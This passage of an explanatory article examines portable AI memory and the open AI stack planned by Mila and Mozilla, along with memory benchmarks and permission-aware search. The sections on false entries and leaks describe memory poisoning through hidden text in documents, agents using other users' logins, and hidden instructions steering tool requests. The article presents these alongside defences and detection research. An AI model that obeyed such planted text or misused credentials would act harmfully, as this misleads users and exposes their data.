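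Google offers the same copy-and-paste method for Gemini, and also accepts whole chat histories. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how a user can download an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes. She can upload up to five files a day, and the import can take up to a day. In April 2026 the feature was open only to adults with personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, though Google has also announced it for British users. Google was still promoting it on 19 November in *ICYMI* (2026). The technician couldn't have used it with a company account, so it wouldn't have helped the manufacturer.

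Imported chats also fall under the new provider's rules. Google uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. The old provider may still have a copy, so a user who moves for privacy can end up with her history at two companies instead of one.

OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory describes no import tool, but users can also move their memories into ChatGPT. *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), a guide for a Taiwanese business magazine, covers moving memory, conversations and Skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) in both directions between Claude and ChatGPT. According to MemoryPlugin, a company that sells memory software, ChatGPT's official export contains conversations but not saved memories, whereas Claude's includes a file of memories. However, users can't import exported data into another personal Claude account.

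Transcripts are also a poor substitute for memory. *The AI Memory Portability Problem*, by the open project Portable AI Memory, calls exports "raw material, not usable knowledge" because they leave out the connections that a system has made over months of use. That seems slightly too harsh, since a new model can write fresh notes from the old transcripts, perhaps even better ones. But it will choose different things to record, and the user will have to correct its mistakes all over again.

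*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that people switching chatbots can't easily separate a health scare or an argument with a sister from the rest of their history, so they move everything or nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, has built an open source tool for this called Selective Memory. It runs on the user's device and uses keywords and patterns to flag potentially sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude archive. The user decides what to keep or black out, then downloads the edited file.

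Selective Memory is a demonstration, and it is still rather inconvenient because people have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. Keywords will also miss things. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that ethnicity or attendance at a protest can be dangerous information in Goma or Aleppo, where a readable archive on a phone could get its owner into trouble at a checkpoint. A tool from Mila and Mozilla would pose the same risk, and the safest option for some users might be to carry no memory at all.

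Unlike these imports, Smart Window keeps memories in the browser and lets the user switch models at any time, so she shouldn't have to move anything when she does. In September 2026 Mozilla added Mistral Small 4, from the French developer Mistral, to the available models. Firefox therefore already has a basic version of memory that works across models, but the memory can't easily leave the browser. As of May, Firefox couldn't sync memories between a user's own devices, and Mozilla's instructions described no way to export them. Neither partner seems to have said whether the joint project will build on Smart Window, although it would be an obvious place to try the result.

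### Open projects and standards

Copying memory to a new provider works for someone who leaves the old one for good. Someone who uses two assistants at once would need a single memory that both can read and update, because separate copies would soon differ. That requires an agreed format and rules for what happens when one assistant changes a note that the other is using.

Several groups are working on parts of this. The Data Transfer Initiative and the AI company Inflection have published a data model for conversation histories, which gives programs a common way to describe who wrote what and when. Fabric has released context-use, an open source program that runs on the user's own computer and converts archives, such as ChatGPT conversations and Instagram stories, into context for agents. An agent can then use that history without logging in to the user's accounts. Claude Mem, a memory tool,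 lets people export records as JSON, a text format for structured data, and import them into a different installation. It checks for duplicates automatically, so importing the same file twice does not create a second copy of each record.

A project at Stanford University comes closest to what Mila and Mozilla have described. *The Future of Personal AI (2026)* proposes a Human Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to exchange the context a user has authorised. Users would control a lasting memory and share parts of it according to their consent, the recipient's role and the purpose. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable Memory* describes plans for standards, governance rules and reference implementations, much like the two halves of the foundation layer.

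The Stanford report came out of a workshop that the Mozilla Foundation organised with the Gates Foundation, Amazon's cloud business and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford published it on 16 March 2026, ten days before Mila and Mozilla announced their partnership. The two efforts could easily be complementary, with Mila and Mozilla building a memory that follows Stanford's protocol. They could also produce two incompatible formats, which would hurt portability. Mila and Mozilla don't appear to have said which they intend.

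Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's company for developer tools, has a related project called cq. *We're building a future where AI works for you*, the company's home page, describes cq as a shared store of knowledge that agents consult before they act, so that what one agent learns can help the others. The manufacturer might find this useful for repair tips, but it would need to keep such a store well apart from its staff's personal memories, because the store is meant to spread information, while a personal memory is meant to control who gets it.

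The law has so far done little to make chatbot memory portable. Article 20 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to obtain the personal data they have provided and, where technically feasible, to have one company send it directly to another. The Data Transfer Initiative says that downloads have become common but direct transfers remain rare, and it doubts that technical feasibility is still an obstacle. Because the right covers data that people provided, it may not extend to everything a chatbot inferred about them, which is often the more useful part of its memory.

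The companies' incentives may explain more. Every provider gains from making memory easy to import, and loses customers if it makes memory equally easy to export. As Fabric argues, the better a product gets at using someone's memory, the less reason the company behind it has to let that memory go. An independent tool from Mila and Mozilla wouldn't have that conflict, but to get old memory out of ChatGPT or Claude, it would still depend on what their providers choose to export.

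## Testing whether the memory is accurate, private and portable

So far Mila and Mozilla have published more about evaluating memory systems than about building them. In early December 2026 they released two free tools. The Agent Memory System Card is a template for developers to state what a memory system keeps, where it stores the data, who can read it, and what the user can edit or delete. HEAMS, the Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems, is software that tests memory systems on performance, efficiency, privacy, user control and security. Mozilla wants people to compare memory systems as they compare cars, as Downes notes in *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* (2026). It has also pointed them to a reference implementation in HEAMS's public code.

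A card records only what the developer claims, so the tests matter more. In WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, Mila complains that developers mostly measure how accurately and quickly a memory helps an agent answer questions, and rarely check the same system for privacy or resistance to manipulation. The announcement gives no scores. Portability isn't one of the five criteria, which is a little odd because the project began with a promise to carry memory from one model to another.

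### Accuracy

*LongMemEval* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of 500 questions, asked in a later session, about facts scattered through long, invented conversations between a user and an assistant. In the version that *ENGRAM* (2025) describes, each history runs to about 115,000 tokens, almost the size of the technician's memory after two years. Some questions require one fact, while others require information from several sessions or a sense of when things happened. Others cover facts that have changed (which press does the technician look after, now that she has moved from number four to number seven?), and some should be declined because the user never gave the answer.

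*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems score between 68% and 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. With 500 questions, chance can shift a score near 85% by about three points either way, so a small lead over a competitor means very little. The total score can also hide a serious weakness. If a fifth of the questions in a test had no answer, a system that answered them anyway could still score 80%.

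LongMemEval is also a fairly easy test of changed facts. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that it spreads updates over two sessions at most, while a real user may change the same detail many times. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) describes a harder test that reversed the facts an agent had stored. An agent that kept adding notes and one that used the latest note when notes conflicted both scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Presumably the agents with memory relied on notes that were no longer true.

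A test with unanswerable questions should count both invented answers and needless refusals, because an agent can become more cautious without becoming more correct. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that this often happened when researchers built a memory on one set of questions and used it on another. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a trick question that refers to something plausible the user never said, and checks whether the assistant accepts the false reference.

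Comparing two memory products is hard because the score also depends on the model that writes the answers. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds an agent information bit by bit, as it would arrive in real use. One part of the benchmark plants facts that contradict common knowledge. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that the answering model may detect the conflict and override the memory, so the answer would be marked wrong even if the memory worked perfectly. Rankings also change with the scoring method. The Agent Memory Leaderboard (2026) sensibly controls for these effects by using the same data, prompts, answering models and judges for every entrant.

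All of these tests grade an agent's answers, but an agent also takes actions. It could tell the technician the new bolt setting and still put the old one in the work order. MERIT, the test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), therefore checks what the agent has changed in a simulated world, not what it says.

### Leaks between people and tasks

A memory is most clearly at risk of leaking when it holds several people's records together. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that an attacker could extract other users' records from agents with this kind of shared memory, and suggested separating records by user and session.

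*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measures the resulting harm by giving agents a shared memory containing 763 past logins from many users of simulated apps. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the memory returned somebody else's login, yet the agents rarely used it. When the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as hers, seven agents used it in 80–94% of runs and changed the victim's account in up to 43%. Writing the owner's name beside each login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. With a clean memory, this labeling led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

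Mila has so far worked on memory for one person, according to WebWire, and plans to look at teams next. But one person's memory can also leak. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with unusual personal details that no model could guess, and had them chat with each agent. Across about 3,800 conversations, the memory that users could view showed roughly 20% fewer details than the agents had stored. Deleting everything helped a lot, but all five agents still revealed something afterwards. When the researchers had Gemini write emails, it disclosed stored details to the outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. They ran the email test only on Gemini, so it doesn't show whether the other agents are better.

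Two invented people are a small sample, but the method is easy to copy. A company can plant distinctive, harmless details in a test account, then look for them in a colleague's account, in outgoing messages and in answers given after the details are deleted. A memory that users can inspect as a file should do better on the first of these findings, provided the file is complete.

### False entries

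An assistant that reads documents can also pick up false memories from them. If the technician asks for a summary of a supplier's manual, hidden text in the manual might cause the assistant to save a note that favours the supplier's parts. She may never see the note, but it could influence a purchase two months later.

The success rates depend heavily on the set-up. An early attack that worked through ordinary queries stored its false entries over 95% of the time and achieved its aim over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that those experiments used mostly idealised conditions. *MemPoison* (2026) later tested ten agents without defences and still found that false entries pushed 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. The same agents got 91–97% of ordinary tasks right, so an accuracy test alone would have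 missed the weakness.

Memory systems that saved whole passages were the most vulnerable to the false message. Summarising the text weakened the message somewhat, and splitting the text into separate facts weakened it more. Saving and retrieving less would also reduce an agent's exposure to false entries, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that eager saving and retrieval make agents better at long tasks.

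Warnings are the easiest defence to add. In one controlled test, telling an agent that a stored text came from another agent cut one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*. The foundation considers that a large improvement but nowhere near good enough for security. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested four kinds of protective instruction against false memories in documents. They worked well for some models and poorly for others, and attackers who adapted could get around them.

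Detection looks more promising. The same work trained detectors on a model's internal activity while it read documents. With only 125 training documents, they scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Even so, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 documents are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would find nine attacks and raise about 500 false alarms. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internal activity, which is a small advantage for a manufacturer with its own open-weight model.

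Less is known about how to stop false entries that arrive through web pages and other tools. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tries to address this gap. Portability makes the problem last longer because a user who changes models takes the false entries with her. If the import drops the entries' sources, she would have to read every entry to find the false ones.

### Portability

In this invented example, model A answers 82 of 100 questions about the technician's work correctly with her memory. Model B answers 74 with the transferred memory and 31 with none. The transfer therefore keeps

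(74 − 31) / (82 − 31) = 43 / 51, or about 84%, of the benefit.

This is easy to calculate and much better than checking that the file opened. But it compares two different models, so it mixes up the quality of the memory and the quality of the models. Suppose B would have scored 90 with a memory it built itself from the same conversations. The old memory then gives B only 43 of a possible 59 points, or 73%. If B would have scored only 76 with its own memory, the old memory gives it 43 of a possible 45 points, or 96%, and a better transfer would have helped little.

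*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) therefore compares the new model using inherited memory with the same model using its own. The test has 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers are random codes, so a model without the memory would score almost zero. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes on the histories, then answered questions using their own notes and the other model's. The last two columns below apply the simple formula and the paper's comparison to the models' average scores.

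| Move | Old model, own notes | New model, inherited notes | New model, own notes | Simple formula | Compared with own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% | 101% | 126% |

Qwen lost 13 points by using Llama's notes instead of its own, while Llama gained 10 by using Qwen's, although the simple formula makes both moves look nearly harmless. The differences arose mostly because Qwen's notes were better. In a preliminary check, they kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, against 64.5% for Llama's. People usually switch to a model they expect to be better, so the first row, where the old notes hold the new model back, is probably the more common case.

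The remedy is to keep the original conversations and let the new model write fresh notes. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes without the originals, they did not recover 90% of the new model's own performance in any of the 48 histories. With the originals, Qwen reached that level in 34, at a typical cost of about US$0.76 each. Llama reached it in none, because it kept hitting its limit on output length. Keeping every conversation is a privacy risk, so Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting the originals, restricting access and setting a deletion date.

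Records with fixed fields transferred almost perfectly, with accuracy changing by at most about a tenth of a point from a much higher starting level of 85–99%. Goyal and Ray designed the fields around the kinds of facts in their histories, so real conversations would fit them less neatly. But structured records did best here, and separate facts resisted false entries best in *MemPoison*, which is a reasonable argument for building a portable memory that way.

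They also tested replacing the embedding model and converting only half the index. This improved accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 11.9 for a full conversion, and the software reported no error.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found a similar result for coding agents, which did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own.

A single percentage leaves out several other things:

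- With 100 questions, chance matters a great deal. Treating the three invented scores as independent, the 84% could plausibly be anything from about 63% to over 100%. Asking each model the same questions narrows the range somewhat.
- All questions count equally. The eight that B lost might concern holiday plans or the safety limits of a press.
- The test takes place on one day. *MIGRO* (2026) also asks about events after the move and about links between old and new events, such as whether this month's bolts match the ones Martin recommended. In its experiments, the new model could keep adding to the inherited memory without losing effective access to the old part.
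- The score would still be 84% if the import had removed the reading restrictions from every note, so someone has to repeat the privacy tests after the move.

### Flattery and misplaced facts

A model that remembers more about a person may give her worse advice. It might agree with her too readily or bring up old facts that aren't relevant. For example, the marathon stored in the technician's memory matters to a question about a sore knee, but not to one about her mortgage.

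Decent evidence supports both worries. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, although Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models with memories from one area of life and questions from another. In the worst combination, memories about education intruded on health questions in at least 61% of cases. Failures fell by a factor of two to twelve when the researchers swapped the memories at random. This confirms that the stored facts caused the failures, but also suggests that the original pairings were more likely to cause them than most of what an ordinary user's memory contains.

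There is weaker evidence that memory corrupts a model's judgement as well as its tone. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), seven of nine models used more validating language about users' personal conflicts when they knew more about the user, but they did not systematically change whom they blamed. Telling users more kindly that they were wrong may even be an improvement.

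The form of a memory may also matter more than the amount remembered. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared short extracted memories with plain chat history, which contains more information. The extracted memories produced 2.38 times as much flattery on scientific questions and 1.55 times as much on moral ones. This may be because extraction keeps the user's opinion but drops the discussion around it. Summaries of whole chats did better than extracted memories at every length tested.

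That is a problem for a portable memory, since short extracted notes are the easiest kind to move and check. The manufacturer can easily test for it by asking the same questions with the memory switched on, switched off and replaced by a colleague's, both before and after a change of model. The tone of the answers may reasonably vary, but the recommended bolt setting for a given press should stay the same.

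## Assembling the open stack and making its parts replaceable

Memory is one part of the technician's assistant. The foundation layer that Mila and Mozilla announced in September also covers the rest of the stack, although other companies will make the chips and train the models. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Hemmadi that he wants "open source across that whole stack".

The planned standard will consist of what Mozilla calls interface contracts, each specifying what one component must accept and return. The reference implementation will run an organisation's chosen models and controls on its own data. Mozilla promises that governance and access control will be "built in from the start", which may be the hardest promise to keep.

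The partners have not named the components they chose for each layer. Mila published no further announcement about the foundation layer between 17 September and 10 November. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's company for developers, has free tools that cover several layers. These are obvious candidates, but the partners may have picked others.

### The parts that already exist

| Layer | Job | Existing open components | What is still missing |
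|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Linux; ROCm, AMD's software for its AI chips | Open chip designs, and software that runs equally well on every maker's chips |
| Model | Writes the answers | Qwen (open weights); OLMo (training data too) | Models that behave alike when one replaces another |
| Serving software | Loads the model and queues requests | llamafile, vLLM | Sensible settings for a given office without an expert |
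| Document search | Finds relevant passages | OpenSearch; PostgreSQL with its pgvector extension | Permissions that stay attached to each passage |
| Memory | Keeps notes between sessions | The reference implementation in HEAMS | An agreed format |
| Tools | Let the model look things up or change files | Model Context Protocol, mcpd | Tools that act with each user's own rights |
| Guardrails | Check text for harmful or manipulative content | any-guardrail, WildGuard | Checks for the dangers of a particular trade |
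| Access control | Establishes who is asking and what she may see | Keycloak, OpenFGA | One set of rules for files, search, memory and logs |
| Application | Gives staff a window to type in | LibreChat | Set-up and upkeep that an office manager could handle |

Every layer already has usable software, so most of the work is in the last column.

Serving software is a good example. Mozilla.ai's llamafile packs a model and the program that runs it into a single file, which works on an ordinary computer without installation or an internet connection. But it suits one person better than forty employees asking questions at the same time. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, handles many requests at once, but somebody has to install it, match it to the chips and decide how much memory each request may use. The foundation layer would have to make those decisions for the manufacturer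 or make them very simple.

A closed service also includes more than a model. *Otari*, Mozilla.ai's launch post for the product of that name, lists what developers lose when they switch to an open-weight model, including code execution, web search and transcription. They are left with "a chat endpoint", an address that accepts text and returns text. Otari is a gateway, a program that sits between applications and models, and it restores much of what they lose. It can run code that a model writes in a sealed-off environment, search the web and have a model re-rank documents by relevance before the main model reads them. It also gives each user a separate key with its own spending limit. The code, in the *otari* repository, has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, so the partners could build on it freely.

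Two of the gateway's features could undo the privacy that the manufacturer installed it for. The web search sends the model's search terms to outside search engines, and those terms may mention an unreleased product. *Introducing Otari* also advertises automatic failover, which sends a request to another model when the first is unavailable. If the backup is a closed model, the gateway could respond to a fault in the server room by sending passages from the company's manuals to an outside provider, without the technician noticing. A reference implementation for private use should probably switch off both features by default, or at least limit failover to other local models.

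mcpd manages the programs that give an agent its tools. According to *Meet mcpd*, a developer lists the tools in one configuration file, fixes their exact versions and keeps the passwords separate. The company can then test the same versions that its staff will use and return to them if an update causes trouble. It still has to use the option, though. The sample configuration in *mcpd-proxy* fixes the version of a Slack tool but asks for the latest version of a GitHub tool, which could therefore change without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

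Guardrails are models or programs that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Mila has some experience in this area, having opened an AI Safety Studio in October 2025 and agreed in 2026 to develop open safety tools with ROOST, a non-profit. In announcing that agreement, Mila (2026) warned that general content filters are not designed to detect the psychological signals that matter when young people confide in a chatbot.

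Ordinary safety filters aren't designed for factories. If an assistant gives a bolt setting of 59 instead of 95, the answer is dangerous, but a filter would let it through because the wording is inoffensive. The same filter might block "How do I kill the motor on number four?" Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, worked with Nvidia on a comparison of guardrails that counts both safe content wrongly blocked and unsafe content missed. To catch wrong numbers, the manufacturer would need to add its own check, such as a program that compares every number in an answer with the passage it came from.

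### What an interface contract does

The contract between a program and a tool can be small. In an example for mcpd on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, a program gets the time from a clock tool by sending one field, the timezone "Europe/Warsaw". Any clock tool that accepts this field and returns the time in the same form could replace the original, but even an accurate one would not work if it required "Warsaw" instead.

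Document search needs a longer contract. In this invented example, the model turns the technician's question about the bolts on press number four into a request to the search program:

```json
{ "query": "bolt torque press 4 last repair", "limit": 2 }
```

The search program returns two passages:

```json
{ "status": "ok",
  "passages": [
    { "text": "Tighten the bed bolts to 85 Nm.",
      "file": "press-4-manual.pdf",
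      "place": "page 31", "date": "2019-03-02" },
    { "text": "Fitted longer bed bolts. Torque now 95 Nm.",
      "file": "repair-log.xlsx",
      "place": "row 212", "date": "2026-08-14" } ] }
```

Nm stands for newton-metres, the unit for how hard to tighten a bolt. The manufacturer could replace OpenSearch with PostgreSQL behind this contract without changing the model or the chat window.

The passages disagree, and the model needs their dates to identify the current setting. If a new search program leaves out the dates, the assistant may wrongly answer 85. The contract must therefore require the date. Its status field must also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. Otherwise, a crashed index looks the same as a company with no manuals, and the assistant will tell the technician that no setting exists.

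The request omits the technician's name by design. The model writes the request, so if it could fill in a name, it could fill in the director's, perhaps because of a hidden instruction in a document it had just read. The application should instead attach a signed login token, which proves who is asking and which the model never handles.

Software can check much of this. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, describes a format called MCP Description for recording what a tool server offers. A developer can use the record to generate documentation or test whether a running server matches its description. A similar record for each layer would let an outside developer find most mismatches before anyone installs anything, but it would not show whether the search program finds the right page.

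Mozilla.ai already has a small working contract in any-guardrail, its common interface for guardrails. According to *Types*, a page of the tool's documentation, every guardrail returns its result in the same format, with fields such as a verdict, an explanation and a score. Mozilla.ai publishes a machine-readable definition of that format. *Introducing any-guardrail* shows that a developer can switch guardrails by changing a name in the code. 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* describes a guardrail that can run either on the user's machine or on 0DIN's service. Only one setting differs between the two, but the hosted version sends the text off the user's machine.

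But guardrails that return the same result may check for different things. WildGuard checks whether a request or reply is harmful, while others look for hidden instructions meant to take over the model. Both kinds return "valid" when they find nothing wrong. If the manufacturer swapped one for the other, every program would keep working, but nothing would check for the problems the first one caught. A contract for guardrails should therefore specify what each one checks for, as well as the format of its result.

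### The OpenAI format and the Model Context Protocol

The partners don't have to invent every contract. Developers already use two conventions widely, and these cover different connections.

| | OpenAI request format | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | An application and a model | An application and its tools or data |
| A typical request contains | The model's name, the conversation and a list of available tools | The tool's name and the details of the task |
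| Who decides on changes | OpenAI, for its own service; others copy what they want | Maintainers within the Agentic AI Foundation |
| Leaves open | Which optional features work, and how well the model uses them | Whether the tool's results are any good, and which documents a user may see |

Many providers and serving programs accept OpenAI's request format because so many applications already produce it. Otari accepts it too, so a developer can often move an application by changing the address, the key and the model's name. The tool Hemmadi mentions for swapping models, any-llm, translates requests for providers that use their own formats.

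Translation can't supply a feature that the new provider lacks. For example, developers can use any-llm to get embeddings from some providers but not from Anthropic. In several such cases, any-llm stops with an error, which is annoying but much safer than ignoring part of the request. Pointing any-llm's ordinary OpenAI setting at another server is also risky, because the tool silently sends that server any OpenAI key it finds on the machine. Mozilla.ai provides a separate setting for compatible servers, which avoids this problem.

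Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and its maintainers now work within the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google's *Scaling AI agents with open standards* (2026) distinguishes MCP, which connects an agent to outside systems, from a companion standard called Agent Skills, which gives the agent instructions for using them. In the factory, MCP would let the assistant open the repair log, and a skill would tell it to check the log before quoting the manual. Such instructions are specific to each company, so the foundation layer can provide a place for them but not their content.

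MCP also changed a great deal in July 2026. Before then, an application opened a session with a tool server, which stored information about it between requests. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a version in which every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. If a tool needs the technician's approval before it creates a work order, it now returns a message that it needs input, and the application sends the request again with her answer. The connection no longer has to stay open while she decides.

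This should help a hospital that runs many copies of a server more than a manufacturer that runs one. Both have to rewrite any tools that relied on the old sessions, or add a program in between that supports the earlier version. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new version a break with the previous standard. In the same release, the maintainers promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. They could remove a feature marked for removal in July 2026 as early as late July 2027, about four months after Mila and Mozilla expect to publish their own standards. Software that follows the March version of the foundation layer could need changes by that summer.

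Soria Parra and Delimarsky count close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits. Automated systems probably account for many of these, but persuading so many developers to adopt a rival would still be hard. The partners haven't announced whether they will use MCP or the OpenAI format. The sensible course would be to adopt both and write new contracts only where these leave gaps, especially for memory and search with permissions.

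### When a new model fits but behaves differently

Mozilla.ai's *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications* promises that developers can swap components without rewriting the logic that connects them. When the component is a model, that promise covers only the code, and the assistant's behavior can still change a lot.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces model A with model B, and both accept the OpenAI format. The format has a field for tool calls, which A uses to request a search. B may write the same request into the text of its answer, so the technician receives a line of code instead of a bolt setting. She'll report that error. It is worse if B doesn't search at all and gives the usual setting for presses of that type, which it learned in training, because that answer is properly formatted and looks just like a correct one. Otari offers its tools to any model that supports tool calls, including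 models that use them only occasionally.

The two models may also accept different amounts of text. Say the application sends 2,000 tokens of instructions, 15,000 tokens of passages and 1,000 tokens for the question and the technician's notes, or 18,000 in all. A accepts 32,000, but the manufacturer's server only has enough memory to run B with 16,000. Some serving programs refuse a request that is too long, while others drop the oldest text until the rest fits. Here that would remove at least the first 2,000 tokens, which are the instructions, including the one to name the file and page behind every number. B then answers without references, and someone may waste time looking for a fault in the search program. The contract should require the server to report its limit and return an error when a request exceeds it.

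Refusals are harder to detect. If the technician asks how to override a guard switch to test the blade, A may quote the procedure in the manual while B declines because the request sounds dangerous. The software records a successful reply in both cases. *WildGuard* describes a guardrail that reports separately whether a reply is a refusal, so it can be used to count refusals. But its main verdict is "valid" as long as neither the request nor the reply is harmful, so a program that reads only that verdict will miss every needless refusal.

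The manufacturer can find most of these differences by running a couple of hundred past questions through both models before it switches. It should compare the answers and count searches, refusals and missing references. If A searched the manuals for 190 of 200 questions and B for only 150, at least 40 of B's answers need a closer look. Small organisations are unlikely to write such a test themselves, so it would make sense for Mila and Mozilla to publish one with the contract for models, much as HEAMS does for memory, and let each organisation add its own questions.

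### A question about the company's manuals

In Mozilla's example, the manufacturer's assistant searches manuals, procedures and past project files, helps staff draft reports and answers technical questions. It can do all this locally, which keeps the company's information in its own environment and protects it from outsiders. But the assistant also creates a new risk inside the company, because one search box now covers files that only some staff are allowed to open.

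The technician asks, "What has gone wrong with press number four before?" The best matches are the manual's table of faults, the repair log and an accident report that describes how doctors treated an injured colleague. She may read the first two. Only the director and the safety officer may read the report. With components like those above, her question would go through these steps:

1. Long before she asks, an indexing program reads the company's files and splits them into passages. It usually needs an account that can open everything, so it has to copy each file's list of permitted readers onto every passage from that file.
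2. When she logs in, the access control software confirms who she is and gives the application a signed token.
3. The application sends her question through the gateway, which checks her key and spending limit. The model responds by asking for a search.
4. The program that manages the tools checks whether she may use the search tool at all.
5. The search program reads her identity from the token, excludes every passage that she may not see and ranks the rest.
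6. The model receives the permitted passages and writes an answer that names the files. A guardrail checks the text, and the application records what happened.

The system must enforce document permissions in the fifth step, before the model receives anything. As with memory, telling the model to keep the accident report secret is not enough. The guardrail in step six can't replace permissions either, because a factual account of a colleague's surgery contains nothing that a content filter would flag as harmful.

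mcpd helps with the fourth step but doesn't replace the fifth. As *mcpd Plugins* explains, it runs checks on each tool request in a fixed order, starting with who is calling and what the caller may do, and ending with a log for compliance. An administrator can mark a check as required, so that the whole request fails if the check does. If she forgets to, a broken permission check might let requests through. But even a working check at this point decides only whether the technician may search. It can't tell which of the thousands of passages she may see unless somebody writes a plugin that knows the permissions of every file.

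Shared logins cause a related problem. In the sample configuration for mcpd-proxy, the GitHub tool logs in with a single access token. If the manufacturer set up its document store this way, the technician and the director would both reach it through the same account and could get any file that account could open. Each request needs to carry the user's own access rights through to the files. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers who adopt MCP spend most of their integration time on authorisation, so having it "built in from the start" would save small organisations a lot of work if the partners manage it.

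In the fifth step, the search program should also remove the passages she may not read before it picks the ten best, so that the model receives ten she is allowed to see. If it picks first and seven of the ten come from the accident report, the model receives only three, even though the repair log had other useful passages ranked eleventh and below. She would find the assistant's answers about press number four surprisingly incomplete, and nobody would suspect that the permissions were the cause.

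Saved copies can bypass the filter. If the director asked the same question that morning and the application saved the answer for reuse, it might give the technician the director's version. The July version of MCP lets a tool server attach a time limit and a scope to some stored results, which should help if the application respects them. Notes in memory need a list of permitted readers for the same reason. The application's log may contain every passage sent to the model, so an IT contractor who can read the log can read the accident report.

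Permissions also change. If the index copies them at midnight each night and the technician leaves a confidential project at 9 a.m., the assistant will keep answering her questions about it for another fifteen hours. The search program could instead check the original file's permissions at each search, which is slower but removes the delay. A small company might reasonably accept the delay for ordinary project files and require the live check for personnel records.

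These faults rarely produce an error message. The technician or her manager would more likely notice one of these symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The answer names a file that she can't open | The search ignored her identity, or the tool used a shared account |
| The answer contains a restricted detail but names no file | A saved answer or a memory note from somebody else's session |
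| The assistant finds nothing, although she can open the manual herself | The index lost the file's permissions, or restricted passages crowded out the rest |
| The assistant still answers questions about a project she has left | Outdated permissions in the index |
| Answers lose their references after a change of model | The new model's server cut off the instructions |

The company should test for leaks instead of waiting for someone to notice one. It can plant distinctive details in its documents, a method researchers have used to find leaks from memory. The safety officer can add an invented sentence to the accident report, such as "The spare fuse is in the green biscuit tin", and ask about the fuse from the technician's account. He should check the passages the model received as well as its answer, because a restricted passage that doesn't appear in one answer may appear in the next.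 He should then ask from his own account, where the sentence should appear, because otherwise a search that finds nothing for anybody would pass the test.

Mila and Mozilla could include this test in the contract for document search. The manufacturer would need to run the test whenever it replaces the search program, because a new program can return passages in the right form without checking who asked for them.

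## Choosing between owning and renting a model

An organisation that installs the foundation layer still has to choose a model to run on it. Mozilla expects open source AI to handle "the vast majority of everyday business tasks" and to cost less than paying a provider for every request, provided somebody first reduces the work and expense of installing it. The foundation layer is supposed to do that. Mozilla hasn't listed those tasks or published a test of them.

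### How far open models lag

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and the best American one is about six months behind. Raschka (2026) calculated these gaps for 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The highest score was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2.

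The method counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score. This gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although Kimi had not changed. The figures may also be too low, because laboratories sometimes have better models they haven't released.

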